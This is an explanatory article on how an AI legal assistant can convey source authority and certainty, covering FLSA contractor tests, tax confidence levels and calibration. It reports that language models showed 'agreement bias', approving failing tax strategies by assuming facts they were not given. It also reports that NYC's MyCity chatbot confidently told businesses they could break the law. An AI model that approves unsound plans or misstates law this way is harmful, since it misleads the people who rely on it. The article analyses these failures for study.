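# How AI Assistants Should Convey the Authority and Settledness of Legal Sources

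## Kinds of legal source and what makes law settled

An AI assistant that answers a legal question draws on some texts that a judge must follow and others that a judge may ignore. Those a judge may ignore, such as a government FAQ, a law firm's newsletter or a software company's blog, are often the easiest to find and read. Lawyers call the standing of a source its authority. They call a point of law settled when the controlling sources agree, so that informed lawyers expect one outcome. The authority of a source often doesn't match how settled the point is. Congress can leave a question open in a binding statute, and a web page with no authority can correctly describe a point that nobody disputes. Someone who has to act on an answer needs to know both what authority supports it and how settled the law is.

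Nearly all the difficulties arise in deciding whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor under the US Fair Labor Standards Act (FLSA), the federal wage statute of 1938. The Act entitles most employees to a minimum wage and to overtime pay beyond 40 hours a week, but independent contractors get neither. Since 2021 the US Department of Labor has published three different final rules on the question, tried to withdraw the first, lost in court over the withdrawal, and told its investigators to stop applying the second.

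### Whom each source binds

In the United States, the Constitution binds legislatures, agencies and courts, and a court will refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with it. The Supreme Court upheld the Fair Labor Standards Act (FLSA) against a constitutional challenge in *United States v. Darby* (1941), and the Constitution has had little to do with worker classification since.

Statutes come next. They bind everyone within their scope, including judges. Congress defined "employ" in the FLSA to include "to suffer or permit to work", and an "employee" as an individual employed by an employer, which is circular. It did not define "independent contractor". The Department of Labor proposed its latest rule in February 2026. Its notice, *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026), quotes the Supreme Court's 1947 admission that the Act contains "no definition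 that solves problems as to the limits" of the employment relationship.

The courts supplied the test for employee status. A court decision settles a dispute between two parties, but the reasoning needed to reach the result also binds lower courts. In several cases in the 1940s, the Supreme Court held that "economic reality", rather than the technical categories of the common law, determines who is an employee. *United States v. Silk* (1947) listed five considerations: control over the work, opportunity for profit or loss, investment in facilities, permanency of the relation and skill. On that basis the Court found that coal unloaders were employees, while truck drivers who owned their trucks and hired their own helpers were contractors. On the same day, in *Rutherford Food Corp. v. McComb*, it found certain slaughterhouse workers to be employees under the FLSA, partly because they worked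 as part of an integrated production line. The considerations all help answer one question, whether the worker depends economically on someone else's business or runs their own.

Regulations are harder to classify because two kinds appear in the Code of Federal Regulations with the same numbering and style. A legislative rule, which an agency issues under rulemaking power delegated by Congress, has the force of law. An interpretive rule only records how the agency reads the statute. The Department of Labor describes its regulation under a statute protecting migrant and seasonal farmworkers as a legislative rule that binds the businesses it covers, whereas its classification provisions under the FLSA are "general interpretations". The department proposed to use one analysis for both statutes by cross-reference, so the same paragraph could bind a farm labor contractor in a lawsuit under the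 farmworker statute but only inform the judge in one under the FLSA.

Agency guidance includes FAQs, fact sheets, opinion letters and bulletins to staff. It does not have the force of law, but under the Portal-to-Portal Act, an employer that relied in good faith on certain written interpretations from the Department of Labor has a defense even if a court later rejects them. Guidance is also easy to change because an agency can usually issue or withdraw it without inviting public comment. The department issued its opinion letter on workers who find customers through a "virtual marketplace" in 2019, withdrew it in February 2021 and reissued it under a new number in May 2025. According to Law360's *DOL Cancels Proposal To Nix Wage-Hour Guidance*, the department also planned to remove FLSA interpretive rules and policy statements that had never gone through public comment, then dropped the plan.

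Commentary by lawyers and scholars binds nobody, though judges do cite it for its reasoning. Vendors' claims bind nobody either, and vendors usually have an interest in what the reader does next. The accuracy of such claims can also change over time, as two commercial pages from the spring of 2026 show. On 30 March, AI Lawyer's *Independent Contractor vs. Employee Under the 2026 DOL Rule* (2026) correctly stated that the department had only proposed a rule, which remained true until November. A page that SMB Compass (2026) last reviewed in April called the same proposal "the new federal rule" and said that it "replaces" the 2024 test, although the page also called it a proposed regulation. The claim that it "replaces" the test was wrong at the time and will become roughly true only when the final rule takes effect. A payroll company's help page on hiring contractors would also count as a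 vendor's claim, however well written.

### Binding in one court, persuasive in another

Whether a decision is binding depends on which court is hearing the case. Decisions of the US Supreme Court on federal law bind every court in the country. Below it are the federal courts of appeals, most of which cover regions called circuits. A published decision by one of them binds the federal trial courts in its circuit and normally later panels of the same court. Elsewhere it is persuasive authority, which judges may consider but need not follow. A federal trial court's decision binds no other court.

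In the standard example, the Sixth Circuit held in *Donovan v. Brandel* (1984) that pickle pickers were not employees under the FLSA, and three years later the Seventh Circuit held in *Secretary of Labor v. Lauritzen* that they were. The Department of Labor notes that both courts applied the same six-factor test. A federal trial judge in Ohio must follow *Brandel* and may find *Lauritzen* instructive, and the reverse is true in Wisconsin. A judge in California is bound by neither and would start from the Ninth Circuit's 1979 decision on strawberry growers, which also used six factors. An assistant that cites *Lauritzen* should therefore ask where the farm is, because the location determines whether the court there must follow the case.

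Not every part of a decision is binding. *Lauritzen* is famous mainly for a concurrence, an opinion by a judge who agreed with the result but wrote separately. In it, Judge Frank Easterbrook complained that without a rule for sorting the facts "we might as well examine the facts through a kaleidoscope". The department relied on that passage in 2026 to argue for giving some factors more weight than others. But a concurrence of this sort is persuasive at most, even inside the Seventh Circuit, although it appears in the same file and under the same case name as the majority opinion.

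Civil-law systems, such as those of France and Germany, start from the code. Earlier judgments generally do not formally bind other courts, although decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court do. Article 5 of the French Civil Code forbids judges to lay down general rules when they decide a case. In practice, lower courts follow the highest courts closely, since a judge who departs from them risks being reversed. Calling a judgment of the French Cour de cassation "binding precedent" would therefore mislead a reader, but probably less than treating it as one opinion among many.

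### Agency readings since *Loper Bright*

For forty years, under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), US courts that found a statute ambiguous accepted any reasonable reading by the agency in charge of it. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now use their "independent judgment" to decide what a statute means. Where Congress has delegated a decision to the agency, the court must determine the limits of the delegation and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. Earlier decisions that rested on *Chevron* remain precedents.

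Courts may still find an agency's reading persuasive. They usually apply *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), an FLSA overtime case in which the Supreme Court tied the weight of an agency's view to the care behind it, the quality of its reasoning and its consistency with the agency's earlier and later positions. The department is weakest on consistency. In 2021 it named control and opportunity for profit or loss as "core" factors that usually outweigh the rest. In 2024 it listed six factors and declined to rank them. In 2026 it proposed returning to the core factors and called its proposal the "best construction" of the Act, whereas a reasonable construction would have been enough under *Chevron*.

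The final rule has the same title as the proposal. On its page for the final rule, *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026), the Department of Labor gives the announcement date as 19 November 2026 and describes the analysis as "substantially similar" to that of 2021. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026), a blog that follows the government's official journal, gives the publication date as 23 November and the effective date as 22 January 2027. The blog is good enough for these dates but a poor guide to the rule's legal effect. It describes the interval as time before the rule "actually controls anyone's status", which is an overstatement for the FLSA because the rule is interpretive and does not bind courts.

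In early December 2026, then, the sources on worker status stood as follows.

| Source | Content | Whom it binds | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLSA (1938) | "Employ" includes "to suffer or permit to work" | Everyone the Act covers, and all courts | In force |
| Supreme Court decisions | Economic dependence, judged on the whole situation | All courts applying the FLSA | In force |
| Appeals court decisions | Five or six factors, with local variants | Federal trial courts in the same circuit, and normally later panels | In force, not uniform |
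| 2024 rule | Six factors without fixed weights | No court (interpretive) | On the books until 22 January 2027 |
| Staff bulletin of May 2025 | Investigators use a 2008 fact sheet instead of the 2024 rule | Department staff | The department was still following it in February 2026 |
| November 2026 rule | Close to the 2021 analysis | No court under the FLSA (interpretive) | Published, not yet in effect |
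| Commercial pages | Whatever the seller wrote | Nobody | AI Lawyer and SMB Compass wrote before the final rule |

In the bulletin, the department told its staff to stop using the 2024 rule in investigations, but said the rule "remains in effect for purposes of private litigation". For now, a government investigator could apply one analysis to an employer while a worker's lawyer cites another in court, and the judge need not adopt either.

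### Four things an answer can be unsure about

"It depends" and "consult a lawyer" are honest enough answers, but they can express at least four different doubts, and the person asking needs to respond differently to each.

Sometimes the doubt is about what a source says, because summaries can be inaccurate. The law firm Duane Morris described the 2026 proposal as "a return to the 'economic reality test'", but the 2024 rule also used an economic reality test. The proposal changed how the factors are weighed. Another firm, DLA Piper (2026), called the proposed analysis a "two-factor test", although it has two core factors, three further factors and room for others. Anyone can resolve this kind of doubt by reading the source.

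Establishing whether a source is still in force takes more work. The 2021 rule was due to take effect on 8 March 2021, but the department postponed it four days before that date and withdrew it in May 2021. In March 2022 a federal court in Texas set aside both the delay and the withdrawal, and ruled that the 2021 rule had been in effect all along. The department then replaced the rule, with effect from March 2024, and an appeals court vacated the Texas decision as moot. The history still matters for old claims, because after the Texas ruling the department applied the 2021 analysis to work done between 8 March 2021 and 10 March 2024. The relevant version can therefore depend on when the person did the work rather than when they ask. In the case of *Silk*, Congress rejected the Court's reading for the Social Security Act, the statute at issue, but made no such change to the FLSA, where the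 *Silk* factors remain the core of the test.

The titles also make the three rules easy to confuse, because all are "final rules" on contractor status under the FLSA with nearly interchangeable names. The Department of Labor's FAQ about the 2024 rule calls it "the final rule" throughout. An assistant that retrieves that FAQ in February 2027 will find a genuine government explanation of a test the department has rescinded.

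A legal source can be clear and current and still not apply to the user's question. The Department of Labor states that its new rule does not affect classification under the federal tax code or displace state or local law. DLA Piper lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with stricter tests of their own. Under California's ABC test, a worker is an employee unless the business proves three things, including that the work falls outside its usual line of business. A person can therefore be a contractor under the FLSA and an employee under California law for the same job. Courts may also apply different tests to statutes that share the same wording. The Family and Medical Leave Act borrows the FLSA's definition of "employ", yet in 2014 the Eighth Circuit declined to apply the economic reality test to a dispute under it. To resolve doubts like these, an assistant has to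 ask the user which state, statute and dates are involved.

A point of law is open when a court could still decide either way after considering every source. The Department of Labor gives an example in arguing against the 2024 rule. A woman works from home, sets her own schedule, turns down projects when she likes, and negotiates her pay with this company and several others. Control, opportunity for profit and initiative all suggest that she is a contractor. But her work may be integral to the company's business, the relationship is continuous, and she has invested little compared with the company. The department conceded that the outcome "may be uncertain" under the 2024 rule. Under the 2021 approach, the two core factors both favor contractor status, so the department considers it substantially likely. Courts don't have to follow either view, and the circuits differ on details that matter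 to her. For example, some compare the worker's investment with the company's, which the Supreme Court has never done.

Her case also shows that legal rules can be settled while their application remains uncertain. The appeals courts agree that the FLSA doesn't cover contractors and that the test is economic dependence. A worker who is an employee on the facts cannot give up the Act's protection by agreeing to be called a "contractor". An assistant can state all of this without hedging. It is much harder to predict how a court will decide on a particular mix of factors, as the pickle cases suggest, though differences between the two farms may partly explain why two such cases came out differently.

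### The model's ignorance and the law's

Suppose two assistants both report a 60 percent chance that the home worker is an employee, but for different reasons. One has never seen the leading decision from her circuit and should do more research. The other has read everything relevant and judges that six courts in ten would rule for her. It should tell her that the law itself leaves the matter open, explain the arguments on each side, and perhaps say which facts would change the odds.

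Machine-learning researchers make a related distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which more information would reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the thing predicted. The distinction fits law only loosely, because judges do not decide at random and philosophers of law dispute whether a hard case has a right answer before anyone decides it. A workable check is whether a well-informed specialist would still be unsure. If the specialist would be sure, the doubt comes from the model rather than the law. A model can also make the opposite error, applying the six factors and announcing a result that no careful employment lawyer would promise. US tax advisers use graded terms for how likely a position is to hold up, while most other lawyers rely on "likely" and "arguably".

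### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers given with that confidence are right. If an assistant attaches "80 percent" to a hundred answers, about eighty of them should be correct. The most common summary figure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence. In each bin they take the absolute gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers. Then they average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

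ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the number of all answers, n_b the number in bin b, and the sum runs over the bins. Take an invented test of 100 classification questions with known answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points | 5 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points | 0 points |
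| 60% | 20 | 16 | 80% | 20 points | 4 points |

The expected calibration error is 9 points, or 0.09. The assistant is overconfident in the answers it states most confidently and underconfident in the ones it hedges. These errors nearly cancel overall, with an average confidence of 78 percent and 77 of the 100 answers right, so the totals alone make the assistant look almost perfectly calibrated.

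A low calibration error doesn't prove that an assistant is useful. If 60 of the 100 workers in a test are employees, an assistant that answers "employee, 60 percent" every time has a calibration error of zero but tells no worker anything about their own case. The calibration error also depends on the choice of bins, especially in small tests.

A deeper problem for law is that the measure needs an answer key. Some questions have definite answers, such as whether the 2024 rule was on the books on 1 December 2026 or whether *Lauritzen* binds a trial judge in Ohio, and researchers can score confidence on these directly. For an open question, the closest substitute for a key is a later ruling or the spread of opinion among judges. One ruling against the home worker would not show that 60 percent was the wrong number to give her. Showing that would take a long run of comparable cases, and the cases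 on worker status are hard to match because they conflict and depend on their particular facts.

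## How US tax rules rank sources and grade confidence

US tax law has written rules for weighing legal sources, and tax advisers have a set of graded terms for stating the result. Both exist largely because of penalties. A taxpayer who understates income tax by a large amount owes the missing tax and interest, and can also owe a penalty of 20 percent of the shortfall. The penalty doesn't apply to an item for which the taxpayer had "substantial authority", even if a court later rejects the position. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) therefore has to judge how well the law supported a position that turned out to be wrong. The Treasury Department set out which sources count and how much weight each deserves in paragraph (d) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1.6662-4 Substantial understatement of income tax*.

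### Which texts count

Only the kinds of sources on the Treasury's list count as authorities. The list includes the tax code and other statutes, regulations (even proposed ones), court cases, tax treaties and congressional committee reports. It also includes several kinds of IRS document, even press releases. Among them are revenue rulings, which give the agency's published view of how the law applies to a set of facts, and private letter rulings, which answer one taxpayer's question about their own affairs. The list doesn't mention the agency's FAQs, and taxpayers can rely on those only within limits.

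"Authority" in this sense is much broader than binding authority. Rothman (2011) points out in *Tax Opinion Practice* that a private letter ruling counts toward substantial authority even though nobody can cite it as precedent.

Conclusions in treatises, legal periodicals and professional opinions don't count as authority, so a leading scholar's treatise has less standing than an IRS press release. The sources behind those conclusions can count, however, if they apply to the taxpayer's facts. An AI assistant could treat a law firm's article the same way, by reading the rulings and cases the article cites and basing its answer on them.

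An IRS audit result is not legal authority. In an example from The Tax Adviser's *Tax benefits from uncertain tax positions*, a company can't use the fact that the IRS accepted another company's identical position on audit.

### How much each text weighs

The Treasury explains weight through examples rather than a formula. A revenue ruling outweighs a private letter ruling on the same issue. A document that reasons from the law to the facts outweighs one that merely states a conclusion. A case that resembles the taxpayer's in some ways carries little weight if it differs on facts that matter. Letter rulings and similar IRS documents also lose weight as they age, and after 10 years they generally get "very little weight". The Treasury doesn't apply this age rule to statutes or court decisions.

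An authority stops counting to the extent that a body with the power to overrule or modify it does so, "implicitly or explicitly". An implicit change is harder to spot because the old document may not be marked as superseded. A letter ruling stops counting if it conflicts with a later revenue ruling, or even with a later proposed regulation. A federal trial court's opinion stops counting if the appeals court above it reverses or overrules it.

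Under Treasury rules, advisers assessing substantial authority generally ignore where the taxpayer lives, which departs from the ordinary rules of precedent. A taxpayer in Ohio can count a favorable decision from another circuit, although a judge in Ohio need not follow it. However, favorable controlling precedent from the appeals court that would hear the taxpayer's own case is enough by itself to establish substantial authority. This approach makes sense for deciding whether someone deserves a penalty, but an assistant that used it to predict outcomes would give the Ohio and Wisconsin pickle farms the same answer.

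### The ladder of terms

Tax advisers weigh the authorities for and against a position and state the result as a level of confidence. "More likely than not" means the position has a greater than 50 percent chance of being upheld, and it is the only level that current Treasury rules define with a number. "Substantial authority" is a lower level, which requires the supporting authorities to have substantial weight relative to the contrary ones.

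The next standard down is "reasonable basis". The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions* explains that a single relevant and persuasive authority can be enough, but that a "merely arguable" position falls short. An earlier rule in the Code of Federal Regulations set a lower bar, under which a position that was "arguable but fairly unlikely to prevail in court" had a reasonable basis. The lowest standard is "not frivolous", which Rothman describes as relevant mainly to lawyers arguing a client's case.

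The two highest confidence levels, "will" and "should", come from professional custom. Rothman takes "will" to mean no material risk of being wrong, and "should" to mean fairly high confidence with a still significant risk. Some advisers also use "realistic possibility of success", a standard from legal and accounting ethics that requires a one-in-three chance of success.

Practitioners have put rough percentages on all of these confidence levels. Rothman guessed at the average answer experienced tax lawyers would give if they had to choose numbers. The tax lawyer Robert Wood published figures in *Why Tax Opinions Are Valuable* (2011), *The Uneasy Topic of Tax Opinion Standards* (2019) and *Seven Reasons To Get A Tax Opinion Before You File With IRS* (2022). *Tax Return Positions, Penalties, and Penalty Defenses* (2022), by a panel of lawyers and accountants (Stults, Wiley and colleagues),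 gives minimum percentages.

| Level | Rothman, 2011 | Wood, 2011 | Wood, 2019 | Wood, 2022 | Stults and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will | 90–95% or more | Nearly assured | 90% or more | Nearly assured | At least 90% |
| Should | 70–75% | About 60% | About 60% or more | About 60% | At least 70% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | Over 50% | Over 50% | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Substantial authority | 35–40% | About 40% | About 40% | About 40% | At least 40% |
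| Realistic possibility | 33⅓% | Not given | Not given | Not given | At least 33% |
| Reasonable basis | 20–30% | About 33% | About 33% | 20–25% | At least 20% |
| Not frivolous | "?" | 10–20% | 10–20% | 10–20% | Not given |

The disagreements are large enough to change a position's label. A position with a 65 percent chance of winning is a "should" for Wood but only "more likely than not" for Rothman and the panel. Wood also lowered the figure for "reasonable basis" between 2019 and 2022 without explaining why. None of them compares the percentages with how often positions at each level actually won, so they don't show whether tax advisers are well calibrated.

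Lawyers outside tax have even less guidance on what confidence words mean. In *A Court Would Likely (60-75%) Find*, Fore (2019) looked at the probability words that legal writing guides recommend or use in their samples. "Probably" appeared in 13 guides and "likely" in seven, but the profession has no accepted meaning for either. Fore proposed tying such words to percentage ranges, as in the article's title.

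Rothman explains that tax lawyers still resist numbers because percentages suggest more precision than the judgment has, and because a legal dispute doesn't repeat often enough for a probability to mean much. Calibration tests on open legal questions have the same problem. But the main levels of the ladder have an agreed order, unlike "probably" and "likely".

### Both sides can have substantial authority

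The Treasury acknowledges that there may be substantial authority for more than one position on the same item. This is possible because the standard requires less than a 50 percent chance of success. If the IRS has a 60 percent chance of winning a dispute and the taxpayer has a 40 percent chance, both positions have substantial authority by most practitioners' estimates, but only the IRS's position is more likely than not to be correct.

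When there are three possible outcomes, none of them may be more likely than not. Rothman gives the example of a transaction that courts might characterize in three ways, with chances of 30, 30 and 40 percent. The adviser may be quite sure which outcome is most likely and still be unable to give a "more likely than not" opinion on it. Rothman contrasts this with a two-sided question that is too close to call, where he leans toward allowing the answer "I just don't know", though some practitioners think an adviser can always pick a side because one of the two must be more likely. An assistant needs both kinds of answer, because it can give useful odds in the three-way case but not when a two-sided question is too close to call.

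Grades for separate issues also have to be combined with care, because a plan that depends on two "more likely than not" conclusions may still be likely to fail. If a tax benefit depends on winning two independent issues, each with a 51 percent chance, the chance of winning both is 0.51 × 0.51, or about 26 percent, as the blog Federal Tax Procedure (2019) points out.

At every confidence level, advisers must ignore the chance that the IRS never audits the return or never raises the issue. The IRS audits so few returns that even a hopeless position would otherwise get a high grade. The percentages therefore describe the chance of winning a dispute on the merits, which may be far lower than the chance of keeping the money. Similarly, when an employer wants to call a worker a contractor, an assistant should say whether the label is correct without mixing in the odds that anyone will challenge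 it.

### A worked example

The following case and the statute in it are invented. A statute lets self-employed people deduct "the cost of a vehicle used regularly in the business". A caterer buys a van, uses it about 70 percent for work and 30 percent for camping, and deducts the whole price on a return filed in 2026. The question is whether the deduction covers the whole price or only the business share.

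| Source | Supports | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statute | Whole price | High | It doesn't mention private use, while a neighboring section limits the deduction for computers to "the business share" |
| Revenue ruling, 2021 | Business share | Considerable | The IRS explained why a plumber could deduct only half the cost of a truck, but the plumber's private use was 50 percent |
| Private letter ruling, 2008 | Whole price | Very little | The IRS allowed a florist the full deduction on similar facts, but the letter is 18 years old and gives no reasons |
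| Law-firm article, 2025 | Whole price | None | It is a professional opinion, and the only authority it cites is the 2008 letter |

An assistant that merely counted sources would overrate the caterer's case. Three of the four favor the caterer, but the article only repeats the letter, and the letter has almost no weight. That leaves a good reading of the statute against a reasoned revenue ruling on somewhat different facts. An adviser could reasonably conclude that there is substantial authority for deducting the whole price, but that the position is not more likely than not to succeed. Practitioners would put that at roughly a 40 to 50 percent chance. The IRS's position also has substantial authority. Another competent adviser might rate the caterer's position one level higher, since a court need not follow a revenue ruling.

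Suppose the caterer loses, the correct tax for the year is $40,000, and the return fell $6,000 short. The Treasury treats an individual's shortfall as substantial if it exceeds $5,000 or 10 percent of the correct tax, whichever is greater. The threshold here is $5,000, so the penalty would be 20 percent of $6,000, or $1,200. Because there was substantial authority, the caterer owes the $6,000 and interest but not the $1,200. If the position had only a reasonable basis, the caterer could have avoided the penalty by disclosing the position when filing or by showing reasonable cause and good faith.

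Small changes to the sources can change how much authority the letter provides. If the 2021 ruling had covered all private use, the 2008 letter would conflict with it and would no longer count as authority. If there were no such ruling and the IRS had addressed the letter to the caterer, the letter alone would normally provide substantial authority.

### How well the ladder suits an AI assistant

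An AI assistant would find the rules for weighing sources easier to adopt than the terms for levels of confidence. AICPA's *Levels of Confidence for Tax Return Positions Chart* (2019), from the American accountants' professional body, defines a level of confidence as the authority needed to avoid the relevant penalty. Smith, in *Tax opinion confidence levels*, matches five of the levels to protection from penalties and notes that "should" has no direct basis in the tax code or regulations. The levels therefore mark the points where penalties change, which may not be the points where a client would make a different decision. Wood (2019) observes that clients want to win, and that no client is happy to pay the tax and interest just because the opinion prevented a penalty.

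The words can also mislead. Practitioners put the bar for "substantial authority" at around a 40 percent chance of success, though the phrase sounds like a winning case. Rothman reports that the hierarchy often confuses clients, and Wood adds that some may not realize the phrases refer to standards. An assistant advising the caterer would do better to explain that the argument is serious but more likely to lose than win, and that the 2021 ruling is the main obstacle.

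Human advisers also face pressure to grade too high. Wood writes that clients cross out worrying passages in drafts, and that some go from firm to firm until they get the grade they want. An adviser may then adjust the assumed facts to justify a stronger conclusion. Fore cites studies in which lawyers overestimated their clients' chances even without such pressure.

Firms review tax opinions, but they rarely apply stricter review to opinions that express more confidence. *Tax Opinion Procedures and Policies* (Hall and Cummings, 2022) presents a survey of fellows of the American College of Tax Counsel. Of 75 respondents, 55 said their firm required at least two partners to approve an opinion, but 71 of 74 said the approval rules did not vary with the level of confidence. Return preparers at least risk a financial penalty for taking an unreasonable position. According to The Tax Adviser, the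 penalty is $1,000 or half the preparer's income from the return, whichever is greater.

### Viable and correct analyses

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested whether language models distinguish between two levels of legal support. It used 36 known US strategies for reducing tax, 29 of them from the IRS's public list of suspect transactions. For each strategy, the models received the background facts, the steps and only the necessary passages of the relevant legal texts. They therefore had to apply the law but not find or rank sources.

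The researchers asked about each strategy in two ways. In the "viable" version, which corresponds to "reasonable basis", the model judged whether it was potentially viable that the strategy met its goals, even if not necessarily correct. In the "correct" version, the model judged whether the strategy actually met its goals under the law provided. The researchers then replaced one step in each strategy so that it would definitely fail, and asked again. A tax expert would call none of the altered strategies viable or correct.

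| Model | Original: viable | Original: correct | Altered to fail: viable | Altered to fail: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 12 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 20 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 of 36 | 31 of 36 | 14 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 31 of 36 | 11 of 36 |

All four models, since replaced by newer ones, said yes more often under the lower standard, so they distinguished between the two standards. But they applied "viable" far too generously. Even o3, the strictest, accepted a third of the strategies that could not work. The zeros in the last column are less impressive than they look, because the researchers had revised the altered steps until the three stronger models rejected every strategy as incorrect. They did not do this for the "viable" results.

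Before those revisions, the models had often treated failing strategies as sound by assuming helpful facts they had not been given. Wood warns human advisers against a similar habit. Blair-Stanek and colleagues use the term "agreement bias" for the models' general tendency to approve strategies. The bias also appeared when the models graded other models' strategies on a scale from 0 to 3. Claude Sonnet 4 never gave a 0, and it graded half of the strategies higher than the human expert did.

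## New York City's business chatbot

In the test by Blair-Stanek and colleagues, the models received the legal texts they needed. A chatbot that serves the public must also find the right text. New York City launched the MyCity chatbot for business owners on its official website on 16 October 2023. Within six months, journalists had shown that it told businesses they could do things the law forbids. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

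### What the city promised

The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services and used OpenAI's models. The city's chief technology officer, Matthew Fraser, later told the city council that the first version used GPT-3.5, "a legacy version" of the model, as transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024).

The NYC Mayor's Office's launch press release, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), promised "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 of the city's business web pages. The topics included complying with regulations and avoiding fines, so the city was inviting legal questions. The press release also described the chatbot as a pilot in its beta phase.

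At the launch event, Mayor Eric Adams said people could trust the answers because the city would limit the chatbot to information the city knew was accurate, unlike the internet, which contains a lot of misinformation. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023), he concluded that users would get "the accurate and correct information". That doesn't follow, because a page can be accurate without covering the question, and a model can draw a false conclusion from an accurate page.

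Public feedback on the chatbot had been "very positive", according to a summary of a council hearing on 8 March 2024 in citymeetings.nyc's *How is the AI tool performing on the Small Business Services (SBS) site* (2024). Fraser testified that more than 19,000 people had asked the chatbot questions by September 2024, as recorded in citymeetings.nyc's *Launch and features of the MyCity business portal* (2024).

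### Four answers and the law

Three weeks after the March hearing, the nonprofit newsroom The Markup published its tests of the chatbot with two local newsrooms, THE CITY and Documented. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot* (2024) reported wrong answers on housing, wages and consumer rights. The following week, Allen's *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws* (2024) reported that Reuters had found more wrong answers, including the wrong minimum wage. The table compares four of the answers with the law in force that spring.

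| Question | Chatbot's answer | Correct answer in spring 2024 | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives | New York City Human Rights Law, Administrative Code § 8-107(5) |
| May an employer take a cut of workers' tips? | Yes | No, though some employers may count tips toward the minimum wage | New York Labor Law § 196-d; also the FLSA |
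| May a store or restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, since 19 November 2020 | Administrative Code § 20-840 |
| What is the city's minimum wage? | $15 an hour | $16 an hour, since 1 January 2024 | New York Labor Law § 652 |

All four answers were wrong on points that a local lawyer could have settled without hedging. The chatbot also wasn't tentative: for example, it added in its answer about cash that there were "no regulations in New York City that require businesses to accept cash".

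Repeating a question was a poor way to check the chatbot's answer. It once correctly told a reporter from The Markup that landlords had to accept vouchers. But when ten of the newsroom's staff asked the same question separately, all ten got the wrong answer, so comparing their answers would have made a user more confident in it.

The law on vouchers has become less settled since then. New York State and the city each have a law against refusing tenants because of their source of income. In March 2026 one of the state's intermediate appeals courts held the state ban unconstitutional in *People v. Commons West*, summarized in the New York State Bar Association's *CasePrepPlus* (2026). The law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King, in *Appellate Division Confirms State Law Mandating Landlord Participation in Section 8 is Unconstitutional*, takes the ruling to apply statewide. Vetri, at another firm, went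 further in *New York appellate ruling reshapes Section 8 housing obligations*, writing that landlords in the state may now choose whether to take part in Section 8, the federal voucher program. That advice is risky for a landlord in the city because the court ruled on the state's law, not the city's. The court's reasoning could still be used to attack the city's law, and Vetri suggests that the city may need to rethink its rules.

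By August 2026, the case had reached the state's highest court, and that month the Legal Aid Society (2026) announced a brief asking the court to reverse the ruling. The chatbot's answer of "no" would still be wrong, but a simple "yes" would now leave out more than it would have in 2024, so a good answer for a city landlord would give the city's rule and mention the pending case.

### How official pages could produce wrong answers

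Nobody outside the project has established why the chatbot failed. Allen reports that neither Microsoft nor City Hall answered questions about the cause. Public statements leave even the chatbot's basic design unclear. Adams described a system that "pulls information" from the city's pages, which suggests retrieval, while Fraser spoke of models that the city updated only with content it "wanted it to learn", which sounds more like training.

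If the chatbot used retrieval in the usual way, software searched the city's pages for passages that seemed related to the question and passed them to the language model with the question, and the model wrote a reply. The reply could be wrong because the collection lacked the right page, the search missed it, or the model misused what the search found.

The best evidence on this is the answer about tips, which Wilkins quotes at greater length in *Mamdani Shuts Down NYC's Disastrous AI Chatbot*. The chatbot began with the city's information on payroll and tip reporting, stating that employers must report the tips that employees declare, and that employees who receive $20 or more a month in tips must declare them to the employer. It then concluded that "therefore" an employer may take a portion. That doesn't follow, because a duty to report tips doesn't give an employer the right to keep them.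 The quoted text shows this error, but its cause has to be inferred. The search probably found a page about reporting tips and missed the ban on taking them, and the model generated an answer that allowed it.

The answer about cash may have had a similar origin. A system can properly say that no rule exists only if it has a complete collection of the rules and a search that would have found the relevant one. The chatbot's two thousand business pages don't contain all the law that applies to a New York restaurant. If its search found nothing about refusing cash, it could properly have said only that its pages didn't cover the question.

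The collection may well have left out the relevant pages. According to the chatbot's page, its source was information published by the Department of Small Business Services, but other bodies are responsible for the four rules. The NYC Commission on Human Rights tells landlords on its *Source of income discrimination* page that they may not refuse vouchers, and the news site Quartz pointed out that the city's website gave the correct rule while the chatbot denied it. The magazine Entrepreneur found the cash rule in the city's consumer and worker protection policies. The rules on tips and the minimum wage are state law. The department's pages may still have covered some of these rules, in which case the search or the model was at fault.

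Outdated information explains the minimum wage error better than it explains the others. The $15 figure was correct until the end of 2023, so the chatbot could have taken it from an old page or from the model's training data. Entrepreneur found a similar error about credit card surcharges, where the law had changed in February 2024. But the cash rule was more than three years old when The Markup asked about it, and the voucher rule dated from 2008.

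Small changes in wording also affected the answers, at least by the time of the NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025). The auditors got no useful reply when they asked about a summer program for a "kid 5 year old", but got a detailed one for a "5 year old kid". Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. These tests show that the system was fragile, but they don't identify which part of it was responsible.

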